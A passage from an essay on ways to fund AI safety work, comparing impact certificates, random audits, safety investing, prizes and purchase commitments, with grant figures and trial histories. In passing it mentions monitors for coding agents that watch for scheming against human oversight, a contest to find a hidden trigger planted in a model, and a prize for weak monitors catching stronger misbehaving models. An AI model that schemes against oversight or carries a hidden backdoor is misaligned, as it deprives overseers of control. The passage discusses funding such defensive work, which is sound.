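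Buyers and founders may also disagree about what a certificate transfers. If a biologist cures malaria and sells all the credit, the buyer can't claim to be a brilliant biologist. Alexander also expects people to object if a teenager builds a water pump for a village and a billionaire then claims to have built it. One answer is to sell only the credit for funding the project, so the founder keeps the credit for the work.

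Deciding how to divide the money is harder. If founders keep half of their certificates and funders buy everything at full value, funders pay twice what the founders needed to raise. Alexander cites an AI safety researcher whom foundations might value at $10 million a year but who earns an ordinary engineer's salary. If certificates worked perfectly, funders might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research. If founders can't keep the gain, it will go to investors who quickly buy shares in an obviously good project but add nothing to it.

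Only founders with savings can afford to wait for payment without investors, and a founder who needs money quickly may sell to investors too cheaply, as the Maryland teacher did. Waiting also makes early funding expensive. An investor who wants 10% a year must get back 1.6 times the original investment after five years, even if the project is certain to succeed.

### Whether evaluators do less work

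Drescher and colleagues claim that if one project in ten succeeds, certificates will cut funders' work to a tenth. If each evaluation takes 40 hours, judging 100 plans takes 4,000 hours, while judging the ten successes takes 400. But this shifts the work of judging plans to investors. If they examine all 100 just as carefully, that takes them 4,000 hours, and the total rises by a tenth to 4,400.

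That would still help if the investors were people who would never otherwise evaluate projects, or who already knew the founders. Manifund found 24 such people in about a week in 2024, when it offered them $500 each to invest in certificates. They allocated about $17,000, including an extra $5,000 that a donor gave to one of them for especially thoughtful comments. But most projects needed much more than $500, and many of the 24 found it hard to coordinate. In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), Chen still describes people with the skills of a good early investor as scarce, and concludes that certificates aren't worth the trouble on a small scale.

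The funder's own saving depends on how many owners ask it to buy. Judging results takes less time than judging plans when:

share of projects offered for sale × hours per result < hours per plan

Owners of mediocre projects have little to lose by asking the funder to pay. If they offer 60 of the 100 projects and each takes 70 hours to judge, the funder will spend 4,200 hours, more than it would have spent judging the plans. A result can easily take longer to judge than a plan because the funder has to find out what happened and what would have happened without the project. In the Manifold trial, fewer of the company's staff took part in the evaluations each month, and they finished the last round a month late.

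A funder could reduce this work by promising to evaluate one finished project in ten, chosen at random, and pay ten times what it was worth. If there were 100 projects worth $50,000 each, the funder would pay $500,000 for each of ten projects. The total would still be $5 million, but the evaluations would take 400 hours instead of 4,000. Each founder's expected payment would be the same as before, and the funder could use some of the saved time to investigate the selected projects much more carefully.

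The main drawback is that payment depends heavily on luck. An investor with one certificate would have a 90% chance of getting nothing, however good the project was. That chance would fall to 12% with 20 certificates and 0.5% with 50. Founders would therefore need to sell to investors who own many certificates, but it has been hard to attract investors of any kind to the trials.

One exceptional project could also ruin the funder's budget. If the sample included a project worth $5 million, the funder would owe $50 million. The funder could avoid this by auditing every large project and sampling only the small ones. Random audits wouldn't remove the incentive to gamble, since the harmful project's expected price would still be 5. If the audits were also the only way to detect harm, the deposit needed to deter it would rise from 8 to 80.

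Nobody seems to have tried random audits with AI safety grants. A funder could start with small, finished pieces of research that the researchers paid for themselves. It would need no investors, and it could exclude dangerous topics by publishing a list in advance of what it will buy.

### Judging AI safety after the fact

Even a thorough audit may not show whether an AI safety project helped. Two years after a grant, a funder can see whether a team finished its research and whether others use it, but not whether the research will make a much more powerful system safer. Most of the final price would therefore still depend on a forecast. Policy work that helps prevent a disaster is similarly hard to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

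The 2023 trial had this problem even with much simpler projects. Devansh Mehta's project, which used hypercerts to build a market for investigative journalism in India, was unfinished when the judges assessed it. Four judges recommended fairly small sums and the fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had ended up predicting the future, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary, and offered to pay up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

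Even the Maryland course, the trial's greatest success, was hard to value. Alexander estimated that it could be worth $100,000, because a few students might give a lot to charity or take up useful careers. He didn't trust that figure, and most of the judges put the value between $5,000 and $10,000. Courses that bring people into AI safety would be just as hard to value.

Harm can take even longer to recognise. A certificate for Open Philanthropy's disputed 2017 grant to OpenAI might be worth a lot to one buyer and nothing to another, and an investor would need only the first buyer to profit. Investors with a lot of money at stake would also have a reason to influence the funders' judgement. Alexander compares the worst case to defence contractors, who can't bribe the American military but have many other ways to win it over.

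Retroactive funding is more promising for work whose users can judge it, such as a dataset or a tool for testing models. A funder could ask twenty safety researchers which free tools they relied on last year and what they would have done without them, then pay the people who made the most useful tools. The funder would still have to check whether companies were using the same tools to build more dangerous models.

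## Using investment, prizes and purchase commitments

Some safety tools have users who will pay for them. A bank whose AI agents write software has a reason to buy a monitor that stops the agents from leaking passwords, because the bank would bear the loss from a leak. Philanthropists can invest in the company that makes the monitor and may get their money back. If a tool has no such customers, a funder can take their place by offering a prize for developing it or by promising to buy it once it exists.

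### What customers will pay for

Customers pay for safety when their own benefit is greater than the price, regardless of how much others gain. A bank would buy a monitor that costs $1 million a year if it saved the bank $1.5 million a year in leaks and lost work. A test of whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon might also cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. But if only $200,000 of that harm would fall on the company that built the model, through lawsuits and lost sales, the company has no financial reason to pay for the test.

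| Work | Who gains most | Likely buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring AI agents | The business using them | That business |
| Protecting models and computer systems from attack | Their owner | AI companies, other businesses and governments |
| Formal checking, which proves mathematically that code follows set rules | Companies for which a bug is very expensive | Those companies |
| Testing models for catastrophic misuse | The public | AI companies, mostly if rules require it |
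| Research on controlling much more capable AI | Everyone, years later | AI companies for part of it, otherwise funders |
| Policy work and checking compliance with treaties | The public in many countries | Governments and funders |

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, names several companies in the first two rows. For example, Irregular tests AI for security problems, Gray Swan attacks models to find their weaknesses, and the AI Underwriting Company writes safety standards and sells insurance.

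Governments can create more customers. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that in September 2026 President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework for outside auditors to assess the risks of AI models. But an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites the collapse of Enron and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. Someone independent would then have to choose the auditors.

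Selling more safety products to AI companies may also improve safety less than it seems to. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that these companies already do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify, so similar work by outsiders barely raises the total. For example, a company that buys a better monitor might shrink its own monitoring team.

### Safety funders as investors

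New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million in 33 deals from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Five companies raised more than half of it. New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, defines safety broadly enough to include ordinary business security, so the total isn't comparable with the grants described earlier.

Philanthropic investors provide a small part of this money. Coefficient Giving will consider funding public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit, and offers to refer other promising companies to investors who care about safety. It warns that funding a company takes longer than funding a nonprofit. Muehlhauser says Coefficient advises on more grants than investments, but it doesn't seem to have published totals for its own AI investments or those it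 recommends.

Macroscopic can spend up to $100 million a year on grants and investments combined, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and it hasn't published the split between them either. The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit was worth about $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and they plan to put any large return back into philanthropy.

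Some venture funds specialise in safety. Juniper Ventures invests only in AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems work as they should), and DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has put $2.5 million into its second fund. The Safe AI Fund gives start-ups $100,000 and mentoring, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. In return, it gets shares at the next funding round, at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million. This stake of roughly 1% would be worth $12.5 million if the company were valued at $1.25 billion and later investors hadn't diluted the stake.

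Goodfire, which makes tools for looking inside AI models, has reached that valuation. Juniper joined its $7 million round in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*) and a later $150 million round (announced in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). In early 2026 Halcyon Ventures joined a $4.2 million round for Asymmetric Security, which uses AI to investigate cyberattacks (Entrepreneurs First, 2026, *2026-Q1 Portfolio News*). In November Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet, backed Sequent, a London start-up that raised $2.2 million to build a tool for proving that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

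A philanthropic investment does the most good when ordinary investors would only just decline to invest. Suppose a company needs $5 million. Investors will fund it without a philanthropist if they expect to get back $6 million. If they expect only $4 million, they will refuse, and a philanthropist who invests the $5 million will lose $1 million on average. The same safety benefit would have cost $5 million as a grant.

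By this test, some of these investments look unnecessary. Lightspeed, a large commercial venture firm, led Goodfire's 2024 round, and investors offered Asymmetric more money than it was seeking. Juniper and Halcyon may have given useful advice or helped the founders stay focused on safety, but Goodfire and Asymmetric could probably have raised the money without them.

### Dollars per decision-maker

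Venture investors can move far more money per person than grantmakers. If Coefficient gives away $1 billion in 2026, it will give about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI grant teams. StrictlyVC's *Anthropic unleashes a version of Mythos* reports that one investor, Justin Ernest, put nearly $400 million into start-ups without a traditional fund. According to Fortune, Sound Ventures turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion.

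These are exceptional cases, and the size of each investment explains much of the difference. The Safe AI Fund would have to choose 4,000 start-ups to invest $400 million at $100,000 each. A grantmaker who recommends $160 million for Resolution also directs a lot of money with one decision.

Investors have some advantages over grantmakers. They can follow a lead investor who has already examined the company and agreed on a price, and they can look at sales. If they care only about profit, they don't have to ask whether the company makes the world safer. A philanthropic investor has to judge both the business and its effect on safety, so copying venture capital won't save much expert time unless somebody else evaluates the business.

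Successful investors also get money they can use again. *When you donate can matter more than where* gives the hypothetical example of Manifund's regrantors selling their notional Timaeus stake, which grew 53-fold, and using the proceeds to fund more early projects. In reality they were donors, so they received nothing. A venture fund could have sold such a stake, though perhaps only after several years, when money may be less useful to the field.

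### When a company follows its customers

Apollo Research was first funded by grants. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because demand for its tests was growing quickly (Apollo Research, 2026). It started a separate product team and added rules meant to protect its mission. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes monitors for coding agents that look for problems ranging from leaked secrets to scheming against human oversight. Leaks already cost customers money, but most customers have never been harmed by scheming, so commercial pressure will favour work on leaks.

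Slow grantmaking can also push groups to become companies. Luthien, which also works on coding agents, changed from a nonprofit to a company partly because grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to influence. The start-up programme it had joined also required a for-profit structure.

A safety company may also start making AI more capable. Goodfire described its early product as a way to understand and debug models, but now also talks about designing them. Plurai, which raised $13 million in November 2026, tests AI agents in simulated businesses and plans to train new models on data from those simulations (Jolyen, 2026, *Plurai Raises $13 Million to Improve AI Agent Reliability Through Simulations*). Better tools for finding faults may make AI both safer and more profitable to deploy, so investors have to judge which effect matters more.

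*AI safety needs startups* argues that nonprofits also drift, because they can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers instead of helping anyone who would use the work. Sales correct this, but they show only whether a product solves the customer's problem. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Hobbhahn's worry that founders can easily justify each small step away from their mission as they take it.

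Investors' priorities can also shift away from safety. A fund that owns shares in companies selling AI monitors has a financial reason to oppose policies that slow AI down, because it would earn less. Putting the shares in a nonprofit removes the personal profit, but the nonprofit will still have more to spend if the AI industry grows.

### What past prizes bought

Unlike the retroactive funders described earlier, a funder running a prize contest announces a target in advance. Anyone can enter, and the funder pays only those who succeed.

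The AI Alignment Prize rewarded the best recent work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano funded the prize and ran it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. They planned to pay $5,000 in the first round but tripled that after receiving more than 40 entries (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*). Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the figures for all four rounds, and LessWrong gives the figures for the ELK prize, which sought ways to make an AI reveal what it knows. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* covers SafeBench, a contest for new safety tests that ended in 2025.

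| Prize | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | about $2,500 |

Entries to the Alignment Prize fell by three quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the final winners, one organiser said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries, and that the prize lacked prestige. The main burden was on the organisers' time. One commenter replied that funders hadn't tried large sums yet, and another replied that researchers would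 change their plans only if they expected the prize to continue for years.

The prize also paid for a lot of work that would have happened anyway. One reader looked at 16 awards and found no winner who had a full-time job outside alignment, though one winner said he had developed his idea in his spare time while researching molecules. Without the prize, another participant would probably have written an essay on a new research agenda much later or not at all. The organiser concluded that money for beginners should come in gradual rewards instead of one big contest.

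Many people can't afford to enter a prize contest. The average ELK entrant received $1,391, which covers 28 hours of work at $50 an hour. A researcher who needs three months and has no savings would do better to look for a grant. A funder could ask for short plans first, pay the best 20 entrants $5,000 each to carry out their plans, and then award the main prize. This would cost an extra $100,000 and require judges to assess plans, which a prize was supposed to avoid.

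Bigger prizes don't guarantee useful answers. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest paid between $25,000 and $50,000 for each winning essay (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft later cautioned readers against concluding that the winning essays had changed the judges' views much.

### Choosing a target

*AI safety prizes* argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will win and judges can easily check the answer. It describes policy as a poor fit, and hardware, AI control and parts of interpretability as more promising. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger that Jane Street had planted in an AI model, an answer that is much easier to check than the quality of an essay.

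The essay also suggests a prize for a monitor that uses a weak model and a fixed computing budget to catch a stronger model misbehaving. Contestants might win with a monitor that relies on quirks of the test model and doesn't work on others. Organisers could reduce this risk by testing entries on several models that contestants have never seen. A prize for improving one method of interpreting models may also still attract entries after the field has moved to a better method.

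Prizes suit donors whose shares are rising, because work can start when they announce the prize and they pay only later. But contestants have to finance the work until then. Independent judges could also put some distance between AI company employees and the people who receive their money.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone makes one that meets a stated standard. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis and killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year. A vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply countries that couldn't pay much.

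In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Under the rules that took effect in 2009, vaccine manufacturers could charge at most $3.50 a dose over ten-year contracts, and the donors added another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. An independent committee set the standard, and the World Bank backed the pledges so that manufacturers could rely on them.

The donors wanted 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised 30 million, or 15% of the target, could receive 15% of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. Pfizer and GSK both signed on those terms in 2010. The fund relied on much larger ordinary purchases. Two billion doses over ten years would cost $7 billion at the basic price, which Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and the countries receiving the vaccine would have to pay.

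By 2016 manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found that coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. That is encouraging, but the two vaccines also differed in other ways. Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that donors had overpaid two rich companies for vaccines they had already developed. A cheaper Indian vaccine, at about $2 a dose, joined the scheme only in 2020. The case is therefore much better evidence that a commitment can expand production of an existing vaccine than that it can lead to a new one.

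### Terms for a safety tool

*AI safety prizes* includes among its candidates a device that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for fitting such devices to existing data centres. The table uses invented figures to outline what a purchase commitment would have to specify.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
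| Function | Blocks training on named types of chip and slows permitted work by at most 5% |
| Test | Three independent teams have 60 days to defeat the device or remove it unnoticed |
| Price | $2,000, of which the data centre pays $500 and the funder $1,500 |
| Quantity | 100,000 devices at that price, then up to 400,000 more at $500 |
| Suppliers | Each gets a share in proportion to the devices it promises, up to 60% |
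| Deadline | A device must pass by the end of 2028 |
| Money | $150 million in an account the donors can't withdraw from before the deadline |
| Changes | A technical panel may add newly discovered attacks to the test but can't lower the price |

The hardest term to meet may be the data centre's $500 payment. Poor countries wanted the vaccine, but few data centre owners will buy a device that limits what they can do unless a law or treaty requires it. Without that requirement, the funder might have to cover the full $2,000 and might still find nobody willing to install the device. A prize for a working prototype would be a cheaper first step.

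A device could also meet the specification but do little to reduce the danger. Developers now train models partly on answers that other models produce, so a data centre that only runs models could still help to train a new one elsewhere. If the test didn't cover this, the funder would still have to pay for the device. Because the funder pays on delivery, a small team would need an investor or a grant to build the device, while a large chip company could pay for the work itself.

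Funders can use a milder form of conditional payment in ordinary grants. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of Resolution's $160 million depends on hiring and computing needs. This protects Coefficient from paying for staff that Resolution can't find, but doesn't tie the money to research results.

### Expert hours

All three methods still need experts, but at different stages. The table gives rough assumptions about how many hours they would need. For comparison, Coefficient's AI grant teams award $23 million a year per person, or about $12,000 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. The earlier figure of $5,000 an hour was a minimum, because Coefficient says only that its grantmakers average more than $10 million a year each.

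| Method | Expert hours | Dollars moved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million investment that the funder leads | 100 before investing and 180 over the next three years | $7,100 |
| $2 million investment behind a commercial lead investor | 40, all on safety | $50,000 |
| $250,000 prize with 100 entries | 100 on the rules, then two hours per entry from each of three judges | $360 |
| $10 million prize with an automatic test | 1,000, mostly on designing the test | $10,000 |
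| $150 million purchase commitment | 4,000 on the terms, testing and disputes | $37,500 |

A small prize with a panel of judges uses far more expert time per dollar than ordinary grantmaking, so it makes sense mainly as a way to find talented people. Of the methods that don't rely on another investor's work, a purchase commitment moves the most money per hour of labour, and much of that labour would come from engineers and lawyers instead of grantmakers. But its experts have to get the terms right at the start, because the funder must pay for anything that passes the test and can't withdraw the way a grantmaker can decline to renew a disappointing grant.
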